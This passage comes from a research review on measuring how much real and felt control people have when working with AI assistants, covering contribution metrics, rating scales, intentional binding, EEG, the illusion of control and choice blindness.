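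The researchers described an incident in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined a tank of milk. The dairy's own operator thought the operator in the incident bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance and quality managers gave ratings similar to the supervisor's. Only one person in each job gave a rating, so this is little evidence about managers in general. But the supervisor had a point about control in one sense, since the milk would have survived if the operator in the incident hadn't pressed the button, though he had no good reason to hold back.

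### Two experiments on contribution and how people rate it

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts and whether they know how much they contribute. Students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors. On each trial, they saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a group of longer, defective items or a group of shorter, intact ones. The groups overlapped in length, so length alone did not always identify the group. A small square also turned red or green to show a classification system's verdict.

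The researchers set the difficulty by changing how far the groups overlapped. Working alone, a "weak" inspector or system would be right about 69% of the time, and a "strong" one about 87%. In the first experiment, 30 of the 60 participants were weak and 30 were strong. Each participant did 100 trials with a weak system and 100 with a strong one, including 50 practice trials with each. In the second experiment, all 30 participants were weak and both systems were strong. One system weighted errors as the participants did. The other weighted missed defects so heavily that it flagged 65% of intact items.

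Douer and Meyer compared three values. The theoretical value is the unique contribution of an ideal participant who combines both clues perfectly. The measured value comes from participants' actual choices. The subjective value is their average answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, to three questions about how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it.

| Participant and system | Theoretical | Measured | Subjective (1–7) |
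|---|---|---|---|
| Weak person, weak system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak person, strong system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong person, weak system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong person, strong system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: weak person, strong system with matching priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: weak person, strong system with different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

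The theoretical and measured values correlate at r = 0.98, and the measured and subjective values at r = 0.94. Douer and Meyer conclude that the model predicts behaviour well and that participants judged their contribution quite accurately.

Those correlations cover only the six group averages in the table, so they don't show that any individual judged accurately. A high correlation also requires only that the values rise and fall together, so the values themselves can still differ. The largest discrepancy in both experiments was for weak participants with a strong system that shared their priorities. They should have contributed 12% but contributed 46% in one experiment and 43% in the other.

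These participants relied too little on the strong system. In the first experiment they did worse with its help than it would have done alone, so they could have improved by copying its coloured square. Douer and Meyer think the participants overestimated their own ability. That is plausible, though weak participants rated their ability lower than strong ones (4.5 against 5.3 out of 7), and some may have found it dull to copy a square. Either way, their higher unique contribution came from errors. A designer trying to maximise this measure could do so by giving people worse advice.

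People's ratings of their own contribution also seem to depend largely on how capable they think the system is. In both experiments, Douer and Meyer found that participants' opinion of the system's ability explained more of the link between the experimental conditions and the ratings than their measured contribution did. If that holds elsewhere, an assistant could change how much people think they contribute just by appearing more or less competent.

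The participants were mostly engineering students, and they did a simple task with immediate feedback. The measure also assumes stable behaviour, so researchers would have to calculate it repeatedly for people who are still learning to use an assistant.

### Agreement without influence

Unique contribution has a more basic problem, which it shares with every measure that relies on watching what people and machines do. It can give similar scores to someone who follows the machine and someone who reaches the same answers independently. Suppose a person and a system examine the same X-rays, half of which show a fracture. Each is right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and neither learns the other's verdict. They will agree on 90.5% of the X-rays because both are usually right. The person's unique contribution is 0.45, almost the same as the 0.47 of the person who follows the system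 90% of the time, even though this person takes nothing from the system.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how such overlap arises. In its model, the human and the AI base their judgements on a common pool of cues, so their judgements share information before either advises the other. Douer and Meyer's rectangles produced a similar overlap, because the length and the coloured square both depended on whether the item was defective. A strong participant who never looked at the strong system's square would have had a unique contribution of about 0.78, even though the system had no influence on them.

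A person's decisions can often match a tool's recommendations even when the person hasn't seen them, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that the tool had great influence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a risk-assessment tool recommends either cash bail or release on a signature. The trial randomized whether the judge saw the recommendation. The judge's decision matched it in 75.5% of the 948 cases where the judge saw it and in 69.9% of the 943 cases where the judge did not.

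Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Since the judge and the tool would have disagreed in about 30% of cases anyway, this amounts to removing nearly a fifth of the disagreements. The judge's unique contribution, calculated from the same counts, is 0.83 with the recommendation and 0.91 without it. It ought to be 1 without it, if the measure captured only influence. (The misprinted formula gives 1.08, which is impossible for a share.)

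Measuring contingency can lead to the same error. If the woman with the joystick always wants the left target in the morning and the right one in the evening, a third assistant that steers by the clock will succeed every time. Its logs will give a ΔP of 1 and a capacity of 1 bit, the same as those of an assistant that obeys her perfectly. But she has no control over it, because it would still steer left if she wanted the right target one morning.

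### Changing the advice or the goal

Salge and colleagues explain that, as a general rule, finding the causal effect of X on Y requires actively setting X and seeing what happens to Y, not just observing how the two occur together. Observed data are enough only if one can rule out both a common cause and an influence of Y on X. One can rarely rule these out with a capable assistant, because much of its capability comes from predicting what the user will want.

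An evaluator can intervene at either end of the interaction. Randomly changing the system's output shows how much the system influences the person. In the X-ray example, the evaluator might reverse the system's verdict on 20 randomly chosen images. The person who follows the system will accept about 18 of the reversed verdicts, while the person who judges independently will agree with about two. If all the system's verdicts were random, the independent judge's unique contribution would rise to its proper value of 1, while the follower's would stay at 0.47.

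Reversing the AI's recommendations is unacceptable where a mistake could hurt someone, and if it happens often, people notice and stop trusting the system. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoided both problems by randomising whether the judge saw the recommendation, without changing it. However, this method measures only the average influence of the advice as it stands, including all the cases where the judge learned nothing new from it.

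Randomly assigning a person's goal makes it possible to measure real control, meaning how much the person influences the outcome. Before each attempt, a coin toss determines whether the woman aims left or right. Because the coin is unrelated to the time of day or her habits, only her aiming can make the cursor follow it. Assistant A keeps its ΔP of 0.9, B stays at 0, and the clock-driven assistant drops from 1 to 0. The coin also makes both targets equally likely, so the outcome she rarely wants gets a fair test. For an assistant that answers invitations, each participant can draw a card to determine whether to accept, decline or postpone, and can rate how much control they felt in the same trials.

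People may not try as hard to reach an assigned goal as they would to reach their own. Someone who doesn't care whether they accept or decline a fictional invitation may send whatever draft the assistant writes, which makes the assistant seem to give people less control than it does. Paying participants for reaching the goal helps. Asking them afterwards what they were trying to do also helps, because it separates attempts where the assistant failed to follow the person from those where the person had stopped trying.

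## Measuring how much control a person feels

Randomly assigning goals shows whether the cursor follows the woman's aim, but not how steering it feels to her. Researchers usually learn that by asking her. Some also look for indirect signs, such as how people judge the timing of events or how their brain activity changes. No instrument in this section measures real control, because someone whose cursor always goes left could still score highly on any of them.

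### Rating scales

*Whose mind is it anyway?* (Villa, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 papers on agency in technologies that augment human abilities. Most of the studies that measured agency used self-reports, often a single question answered on a seven-point scale.

Studies of felt control differ more in the questions they use than in their rating scales. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, had people press a key to play tones and asked, "How confident do you feel that your key presses produced the tones?" Didion and colleagues asked how far people felt they had caused a game character to move, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement"). Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*,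 asked how much control people felt over the outcome, on a slider from 1 ("No Control") to 100 ("Full Control").

These wordings are not interchangeable. Didion and colleagues treat answers about causing a movement as judgements of control, but a person can cause something without controlling it, as the holder of the pendulum does. The woman whose pointer drifts onto Send might agree that she caused the message to be sent, since she began the movement, but deny that she controlled where the pointer went.

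Other wordings bring in things besides control. "The movement felt like mine" is about ownership. Villa and colleagues found that virtual-reality studies often put their agency question in a questionnaire about owning a virtual body. "I am responsible for the message" can make people think about blame, and "I'm happy with how it went" is about satisfaction. An evaluator who averages these answers into one agency score can't tell which of them the assistant changed.

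It is better to ask a person separately whether she felt she caused the result, whether she felt she controlled it, and whether she was satisfied with it. It also helps to add a question whose answer can be checked, such as "If you had wanted Cancel, where would the pointer have gone?" Her answer shows what she believes about her control, and a trial in which she aims for Cancel can test that belief.

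Ratings also need reference points. In one of Le and colleagues' conditions, people only watched a circle stop growing by itself, yet they rated their control at 32 out of 100 on average. When they stopped the circle themselves, the average was 69. A rating of 60 for an assistant is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the same people rate their control when they have none and when they have full control.

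Le and colleagues asked people how much control they felt after every trial, Didion and colleagues after every 18 trials, and Dewey and Knoblich after each block of trials. Frequent questions let people answer while the experience is fresh. But according to *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*, asking may change the experience or lead people to give the answer they think the researcher wants. Asking at the end interrupts less but relies more on memory.

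People's ratings of their control also depend on what they did just beforehand. In *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*, Ma, Hommel and Chen (2019) first gave people a period in which what they saw was either 100% or 0% consistent with what they did, then a task in which it was 50% consistent. Ratings shifted away from the earlier experience if there was a short break in between, and towards it if there was no break. Anyone comparing two assistants should therefore vary the order and keep the break the same. Neither precaution removes the systematic errors people make when they judge their own control.

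### Intentional binding

Intentional binding is the most widely used indirect measure. The original method uses a Libet clock, a dial whose hand goes round about once every 2.5 seconds. Siebertz and Jansen (2025), in *Is the temporal binding effect in the Libet clock-task based in spatial working memory?*, describe the procedure. On some trials, the participant presses a key, nothing follows, and she reports where the hand was when she pressed. On others, a tone plays by itself and she reports where the hand was when she heard it. On the rest, her press triggers the tone, usually about 250 milliseconds later, and she reports the time of either the press or the tone.

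Suppose her average errors are as follows.

| | Event on its own | Press triggers tone | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 10 ms too early | 5 ms too late | 15 ms later |
| Tone | 15 ms too late | 45 ms too early | 60 ms earlier |

When her press triggers the tone, she places the two events 250 − 5 − 45 = 200 ms apart. Her errors for the separate events would have put them 250 + 10 + 15 = 275 ms apart. The binding is the difference, 75 ms, which combines a 15 ms shift for the press and a 60 ms shift for the tone. Both shifts are typical. Siebertz and Jansen give 10–20 ms for the press and 40–90 ms for the tone. Her shifts are only about 2 and 8 degrees on the dial, so researchers need many trials to measure them. Researchers have also repeatedly found that the two shifts are uncorrelated across people, so their sum may combine two different processes.

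It is hard to watch a clock while steering a cursor, so in studies of computer use, researchers often ask participants to estimate the delay between action and result directly. The participant states the delay in milliseconds or holds down a key for as long as she thinks it lasted. If the true delay is 400 ms and she says 350 ms after pressing a key but 430 ms after watching the same events, the binding is 80 ms. The watching condition is needed because some people give low estimates for everything.

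Binding works best with actions whose effects follow within a second. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) recommends it for many such interactions but says it may not suit much longer ones. Binding would be hard to use with an assistant that takes ten minutes to book a flight.

How people are asked can also change the result. Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026), in *Method matters*, had people either estimate intervals or reproduce them online, at seven delays from 200 to 2,600 ms. The two methods gave different and often opposite patterns. Where acting and watching differed, people judged the intervals as shorter after watching, which is the opposite of the expected direction. Silver and colleagues admit that their watching condition was flawed, because the on-screen press was instantaneous while a real press begins with a finger movement.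 But both methods used the same watching condition, so the flaw doesn't fully explain why their results differed.

### Whether binding reflects intention

Intentional binding got its name because researchers assumed that intention produces it, which many now doubt. Siebertz and Jansen describe an experiment by Kirsch and colleagues in which a motor moved the button and the participant's finger. Binding was about as strong as when participants pressed the button themselves. In another experiment, by Schwarz and Weller, the clock hand changed colour before or after a press or a tone, and participants had to remember the colour. The times they reported shifted towards the colour change, even though it caused nothing.

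Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, blame confounded conditions in earlier studies for the continuing dispute. One possible confound is movement, since people who press a key move and people who watch do not. Le and colleagues cite Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues, in *Intentional Binding*, on how body movement influences perceived time. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* lists predictability, attention and perceptual certainty as other possible confounds. Siebertz and Jansen tested another explanation, that people mix up two remembered positions of the clock hand, and found little support for it in experiments with 104 and 94 participants.

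*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of 75 published studies, provides the best evidence for a link with voluntary action. It found a modest shift for actions and a large one for outcomes, and both were greater when the action was more voluntary. The outcome shift also depended on the delay, on whether the outcome was pleasant, and on which sense perceived it. Fundação Bial's *Did you know that the control you feel influences your action?* (2025) describes another meta-analysis, by Mariano and Zapparoli, of 21 studies with more than a thousand people. That meta-analysis also found that the effect depends on how people act and what follows.

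Pooling studies doesn't remove a confound that they share, so the meta-analyses don't fully resolve the critics' objections. Voluntary action probably strengthens an effect that can also arise without it. A difference in binding between two assistants is therefore hard to interpret unless they match in delay, feedback, predictability and how much the person moves. An assistant that takes over part of a movement usually changes at least one of these.

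Binding also has little relation to what people report feeling. Dewey and Knoblich tested 78 people and found that binding did not correlate significantly with their ratings or with sensory attenuation. Sensory attenuation is another indirect measure, based on the tendency to hear one's own sounds as quieter. Every key press played a tone, so the ratings may have varied too little to show a correlation. But *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no relation between binding and scores on a general agency questionnaire, among either patients or controls, and *Revisiting the link between body and agency* found none between binding and ratings of involuntariness and effort.

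Delay may affect the two measures in opposite ways. Dewey and Knoblich found greater binding at longer delays, but people usually give lower ratings of control when an effect comes late. A slow assistant could therefore score higher on binding and lower on ratings.

Researchers sometimes trust the measure too much. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* found no binding in virtual reality, and at delays of 400 and 600 ms it found that time was compressed more for passive movements than for active ones. It concludes that the participants had no implicit sense of agency. But the same result would appear if they felt agency and the measure failed to detect it.

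### Instructing a computer

Two recent studies show how much results can differ between measures. Didion and colleagues based their first experiment on earlier work in which one person's key press prompted another person to act. They replaced the second person with a computer, ran the experiment online with 36 people and analysed data from 35 of them. The participant pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved that way. In the specific condition, the participant chose the direction with an arrow key. In the general condition, the participant pressed the space bar and the computer chose the direction at random.

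After each trial, participants estimated one of the three intervals. They underestimated the interval from key press to beep, got the interval from beep to voice about right, and overestimated the interval from voice to movement. Whether they had chosen the direction made no significant difference.

The second experiment, with 50 people (47 analysed), dropped the beep, so the participant's key press led directly to the voice command. A ghost then moved left or right, and its movement now gained or lost 10 points. On average, participants judged the interval between the key press and the command 42 ms too short, which Didion and colleagues interpret as a feeling of agency over the computer's response. They judged the interval between the command and the movement 31 ms too long, but this error was not significantly different from zero. Again, choosing the direction made no significant difference.

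In their ratings, people mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction, and mostly denied it when the computer had chosen it. They denied it in the second case whether they gained or lost points, so they weren't just taking credit for success.

Didion and colleagues take binding to reflect a person's feeling of agency and the ratings to reflect their judgement of it. They note that people respond to computers in some of the ways they respond to other people, which fits the similar results when one person instructs another. They suggest adding deliberate pauses or obstacles ("friction") to interfaces so that people consider their responsibility for what they have asked a computer to do.

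The binding result is weaker evidence than the ratings. Didion and colleagues used a regression to remove the effect of interval length from the estimates, then analysed what was left. If one regression covered all the trials, as their description suggests, the leftovers average about zero, so a negative figure for one interval requires a positive one for another. They report a similar pattern without the correction, at least in the first experiment. But the intervals also started with different events (a key press and a computer's voice), and there was no condition in which people only watched. The experiments show that people judged the intervals differently, but they don't convincingly show that people felt agency in one and not the other.

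### A partner who could step in

Le and colleagues ran two online experiments in which participants pressed the space bar to stop a growing circle. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but if the circle turned red they lost the most. They worked alone in some blocks and in others with "Bobby", an artificial partner shown as a smiling avatar, which could also stop the circle. Bobby was programmed to do so on 30% of trials, and only once the circle had passed 80% of its maximum size. After each trial, participants held down a key to reproduce the delay between a tone, which sounded when the circle stopped, and a colour change. They then rated their control.

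The analysis covered 123 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second, and used only trials in which the participant acted. The second experiment added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act. The binding figures here are the reproduced interval divided by the real one, so a lower figure means more binding.

| | Control, 1–100 (first / second) | Reproduced ÷ real interval (first / second) |
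|---|---|---|
| Watching the circle stop by itself | 32 / not given here | 1.10 / not given here |
| Alone | 69 / 72 | 0.98 / 0.89 |
| Bobby watching | not tested / 70 | not tested / 0.87 |
| Bobby able to act | 63 / 62 | 0.91 / 0.84 |

When Bobby could act, people reported less control but showed more binding than when they worked alone. The standardised effect sizes were 0.28 and 0.58 for the fall in ratings, and 0.24 and 0.28 for the rise in binding. The evidence for the fall in ratings is much stronger. When the experiments are combined, the data favour a difference in ratings by more than 1,000 to 1, but a difference in binding by only about 3 to 1.

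Le and colleagues think that ratings fell because people shared responsibility with Bobby and found it harder to decide whether to act. They suggest that binding rose because people could have left the job to Bobby and chose to do it themselves, or because the mind marks its own actions more clearly when someone else might have acted. They made no prediction about binding beforehand, so these explanations still need testing. According to *Choice effects on temporal binding of action and outcomes*, some studies find that limiting choice weakens binding and others don't. Le and colleagues say that binding increased only if Bobby was able to act, but binding when he could act did not differ significantly from binding when he only watched.

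The lower ratings may have been accurate. When participants worked alone, the circle stopped in time only if they pressed the key. With Bobby, it would also have stopped on about 30% of trials if they had done nothing, so the contingency (ΔP) between pressing the key and the circle stopping fell from 1 to about 0.7, ignoring late presses. In Didion and colleagues' game, the contingency between the key and the direction was 1 when people chose and 0 when the computer did. In both studies, the ratings changed in the same direction as real control, but binding did not. This may not hold for harder cases, because both tasks were simple and the researchers did not hide who chose the direction or that Bobby could act.

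### Brain recordings

A brain recording could in principle follow felt control from moment to moment without interrupting the person. Villa and colleagues tried this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They reanalysed data from 27 people who played a card game twice. Before one session, the experimenters told the players that an AI system would read their brain activity and play inaudible sounds to help them choose cards. No such system existed, and the experimenters had rigged the game in both sessions.

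Brain activity in the alpha and low beta bands was slightly stronger (by 0.13 and 0.15 units) when people believed they had help. Villa and colleagues conclude that this belief reduced the sense of agency. However, an earlier study they cite linked stronger activity in these bands to a greater sense of agency, and parts of their discussion describe the activity as weaker with help. Turning over a winning card instead of a losing one changed the activity by 1.38 and 0.95 units, several times as much as believing they had help.

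Nobody asked these participants how much control they felt, because the question might have drawn attention to what the study was about. So the recordings can't show whether the signal reflects felt control or something else. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that attention, mental effort and fatigue affect the same frequency bands.

Brain scans give a more consistent picture of the regions involved. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* pooled 48 imaging studies and linked voluntary action to the cerebellum and two areas that help prepare movements. But these results are averages over many people and tasks, so they don't allow an evaluator to read one user's felt control from a scan.

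### Choosing an instrument

| What the evaluator wants to know | What to use | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Whether users think they caused or controlled a result | Separate ratings of causing, controlling and satisfaction | Include conditions with no control and with full control |
| Whether users understand what the assistant will do | Predictions of what would happen if they wanted something else | Check the predictions in trials with assigned goals |
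| How users experience actions that last under a second | Ratings, with binding as a supplement | Match delay, feedback and movement; include a watching condition |
| How users experience work that takes minutes or days | Ratings during and after the work, with interviews | Ask about particular decisions as well as the whole task |
| How felt control changes while someone acts | Brain recordings, for exploratory research only | Collect ratings in the same sessions |

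For most assistants, a few well-worded ratings will be more useful than binding or EEG. If an evaluator uses both binding and ratings and the results conflict, averaging them would hide the conflict. The ratings are better evidence of what users believe about their control, and those beliefs are likely to affect whether users check the assistant's work or take over from it.

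## Common errors in judging one's own control

An evaluator who relies on ratings needs to know how people misjudge their own control. The best-known error is the illusion of control, though parts of the evidence for it are weaker than textbooks suggest. People also underestimate control they do have, and they often don't notice when they get something other than what they chose.

### Games of chance

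In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the objective odds justify. She thought it arises when a game of chance has features of a game of skill, such as choice, competition, familiarity or involvement. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes two of her six studies. In one, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. Twenty-seven chose their ticket, and 26 took the one the experimenter handed them. When the experimenter later offered to buy the tickets back, the choosers asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96. In the other, participants learned their ticket's three numbers either over several days or all at once, and could then exchange the ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those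 who learned the numbers gradually, 64% kept their ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

Asking a high price for a ticket doesn't show that someone expects it to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion*, point out that people who chose their ticket may have picked a favourite player, or imagined how they would feel if they sold the ticket and it won. In 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people, they found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to win. In the first experiment, participants either chose three numbers from 1 to 6 or received three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer then picked one of their numbers. On a nine-point scale, those who chose rated their chances at 5.49, and those given numbers rated theirs at 5.45. In another experiment, participants could bet up to 50 cents on a number, and both groups bet 21 cents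 on average.

Some later experiments in the series hid a prize in one of several boxes, and a minority of choosers rated their own box as the likeliest to contain it. But when Klusowski and colleagues also collected ratings before the choice, these people already favoured that box, so the choice reflected a false belief rather than creating it. Clark and Wohl find this convincing but suspect that it refutes a view Langer did not hold. Real lottery players choose family birthdays and avoid 1-2-3-4-5-6 because of beliefs they already hold about numbers, and Langer thought that choice was one of several things that encourage such beliefs.

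Langer's other factors have had mixed results too. Chodzynska (2020) repeated the study on familiarity and found no effect of familiar symbols, though telling people the odds reduced the illusion without removing it. Langer and Roth reported that a run of early wins makes people think they are good at a task of pure chance. *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a successful online replication from 2022 with a smaller effect than expected. However, *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* found that people felt most control when their success rate rose during the session, although they remembered about the same number of successes whatever the pattern. An assistant that gradually adapts to its user produces this kind of rise, so an evaluator should record when successes occur as well as how many.

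These results suggest that giving a user three drafts to choose from won't by itself make her think she has control she lacks. If her ratings go up, the evaluator should first check whether choosing got her a better draft.

People may feel in control when a device responds to their action, even if the action doesn't affect the outcome. Clark and Wohl describe slot machines with a button for stopping the reels. The machine settles the result when the reels start to spin, yet many gamblers who press the button and win feel that they caused the win. Clark and Wohl also describe a study in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can provoke intense anxiety. Patients who had a dial that supposedly reduced the gas had fewer symptoms, even though the dial did nothing. So a user's relief or calm is not evidence that a control works.

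People will also pay for control that has no real effect. In *Let Me Take The Wheel* (Tobias-Webb, Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues, 2016), 78 people played a card-guessing game in which they could sometimes buy such control. Those who paid more often also gave higher ratings of control in a separate task, but did not show significantly more intentional binding. This is another reason to prefer ratings to binding for predicting what users will do.

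### The button and the light

In 1979 Alloy and Abramson asked students to choose whether to press a button, watch whether a light came on, and then judge how much control they had had. In the first experiment, pressing made a difference, with contingencies (ΔP) of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the students judged their control fairly well. In the second, pressing made no difference (ΔP = 0), and the light came on in 25% of trials in one version and 75% in the other. When the light came on often, students who weren't depressed thought they had some control, while mildly depressed students were more accurate.

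Later studies have confirmed that frequent success makes people think they have control. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* calls this the outcome density effect. It also reports that people can be sensitive to quite small changes in contingency, so they aren't simply counting successes. Still, the effect is a serious problem for anyone testing assistants. The assistant that always sends the cursor left gives the woman with the joystick no control, but she succeeds 80% of the time, which can make her think she has it.

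Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012), in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, suggest that how often people act helps explain how much control they think they have. They told 49 students to press the space bar to make a flash reappear quickly. The program had fixed the timing in advance, so the flash came back quickly on 76% of the 50 trials whatever the students did. On average, the students rated how far the flashes had depended on their actions at 37 out of 100, and those who pressed more often gave higher ratings.

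This happens because people who press often rarely see what happens when they don't. Someone who presses on 45 of 50 trials sees about 34 quick flashes after a press, but has only five trials without a press for comparison. Someone who presses on 25 trials sees 19 quick flashes after a press and 19 without one, which makes it much clearer that pressing has no effect. Students with more depressive symptoms pressed less often, and once Blanco and colleagues allowed for this, the symptoms no longer predicted the ratings. In a second study of 198 people, they used instructions to change how often participants pressed, and mood again stopped making a difference.

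Like the student who presses every time, a user whose assistant is always on and who always tries to steer never sees what the assistant would do if she did nothing. Asking her to leave the joystick alone on some attempts, or to aim for something she doesn't want, should help both her and the evaluator judge how much control she has.

### Are depressed people more realistic?

Psychologists called the other half of Alloy and Abramson's result depressive realism. If it were reliable, an evaluator might have to consider users' moods when interpreting their ratings. Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, looked for it in 246 online workers and 134 students and did not find it. In one sample, people with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control.

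Alloy rejects this replication as a test of her work. According to Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, she objects that the new team repeated only the second of her four experiments, which had the least robust findings, and asked for judgements throughout the task instead of at the end. She adds that the team measured depression before the day of the experiment, and that it found no illusion of control in people who weren't depressed, which left depressed people little room to be more realistic. The last objection seems the strongest. But a 2012 meta-analysis of 75 studies had already found that the effect was small and depended on the method.

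Earlier and later studies have had mixed results. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* found that people with few depressive symptoms rated their control at 14.9 on average and people with more symptoms at 1.2, when the right answer was 0, but the difference was only just significant (p = .047). *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* found an illusion of control in every group. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* found that patients were more negative than other people throughout, and that their correct judgments of having no control came largely from applying the wrong rule to poor information.

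People who always say they have hardly any control will be right whenever they have none, so an evaluator who tests them only in that situation can't tell good judgement from pessimism. The evaluator has to test people at several levels of control.

### Errors in both directions

Most of the classic experiments gave people no control, so the only possible mistake was to overestimate it. *Keeping the illusion of control under control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) also tested people who had a lot of control. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins) summarises one design, in which participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. They overestimated their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it when clicking worked 85% of the time, and judged it accurately when clicking always worked.

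These data need a caveat because other researchers have alleged that some of Gino's other papers contain fabricated data. Her co-authors have been recording who handled the data for the papers they wrote with her. On the Many Co-Authors page for *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, Moore states that Gino handled all the data files for this paper and that he never had the raw data. He adds that a direct, preregistered replication of the second study largely reproduced its results. Evidence from outside the group includes Cobbs's 1990 dissertation, which found that 72 people overestimated low control and underestimated high control.

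Gino and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that people estimate their control imperfectly, which doesn't require them to want to feel in control. Imperfect estimates produce the pattern partly because control has a minimum and a maximum. Someone with no control who misjudges it can only guess too high, and someone with complete control can only guess too low. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, use a similar idea to explain why people are sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident.

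The other reason is that people who are unsure what they saw fall back on a rough prior guess. A simple way to write this is

judged control = w × (what the evidence suggests) + (1 − w) × (prior guess)

where w runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the evidence is clearer. If the prior guess is 50 out of 100 and the evidence is right on average, the ratings come out as follows.

| Real control | Judged, with clear feedback (w = 0.9) | Judged, with unclear feedback (w = 0.4) |
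|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 |
| 15 | 18.5 | 36 |
| 85 | 81.5 | 64 |
| 100 | 95 | 70 |

This account fits the accurate ratings at 100% in the mouse experiment if w was close to 1 there. That is plausible because people have little reason for doubt when every click works.

This matters when comparing assistants, because some may show the effects of the user's actions more clearly than others. With the weights above, an assistant that gives the user 75% control and clear feedback would be rated 72.5, while one that gives complete control but unclear feedback, perhaps because the pointer lags, would be rated 70. An evaluator relying on these ratings would prefer the assistant that gives less control. It is better to have people rate each assistant at several known levels of control and compare the resulting curves than to subtract a fixed amount for "the illusion of control", because the error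 changes sign between low and high control.

Imprecision can't fully explain these errors, though. If people fell back on the same prior guess, then when they had no control over the light, they would give similar ratings whether it came on often or rarely. Cobbs concluded that all the participants based their estimates on how often they succeeded rather than how much control they had. An evaluator therefore also has to make the assistants succeed equally often.

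### Taking credit for someone else's action

In Wegner and Wheatley's experiment with the shared mouse, students rated forced stops as almost as intentional as free ones. Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman later had participants look in a mirror while a person hidden behind them reached forward, so that this person's arms appeared where their own would normally be. Participants who heard each instruction before the arms carried it out reported more control over the arms than those who heard no instructions. Participants knew the arms belonged to someone else, so the higher ratings may partly reflect a guess about what the experimenters wanted. But an assistant that displays a suggestion just before acting on it gives its user the same kind of preview, and might also raise her ratings of her own control.

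A card trick provides a cleaner test, because the experimenter can keep the person's action the same and change only whether it affects the outcome. In *The apparent action causation*, Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) had 60 people cut a deck wherever they liked. The experimenter laid one pile across the other, asked the participant's name as a distraction, then lifted the upper pile and told them to take "their" card. Half the participants got the card they had cut to, and the other half got the deck's original top card, regardless of where they had cut.

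Only two of the 30 people in the second group worked out that the experimenter had forced the card on them. Before looking at the card, participants rated their control over it at 47 out of 100 on average, with no detectable difference between the groups. The groups were small, so the data don't rule out a difference of nearly half a standard deviation in either direction.

Those ratings are limited evidence that people misjudged their control, because even those who got the card they had cut to could not see the cards and so had no way of choosing an ace. They caused the result without controlling it, so a middling rating was reasonable. The trick still shows that people can't easily tell whether an action of theirs had any effect.

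In a second experiment, with 90 people, Pailhès and Kuhn found that misdirection made no difference in this trick, though magicians attribute its success mainly to the delay and the distraction. They think people answer an easier question than the one that matters, perhaps noting that they cut freely without checking whether the cut determined the card. When asked separately, participants in the first experiment rated their freedom to cut at 78, far above their control over the card. A user of an assistant may likewise be right that nobody interfered with her choice but wrong that it had any effect, so an evaluator should ask about both.

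### Choice blindness

People can also fail to notice that an outcome contradicts their choice, which psychologists call choice blindness. In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they preferred, secretly switched the pictures, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. When they missed a switch, many justified their "choice" with details of the face they had rejected.

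Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to people judging AI answers, since developers use such judgements to train language models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers and picked the better one. On four of the 20 trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their selection, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer linking Lucifer to the planet Venus. When the page showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

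Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% for the share of swaps missed. That interval treats the 200 swaps as independent, but each person contributed four, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater. It would have to be much greater to change the conclusion that most people miss most swaps under these conditions.

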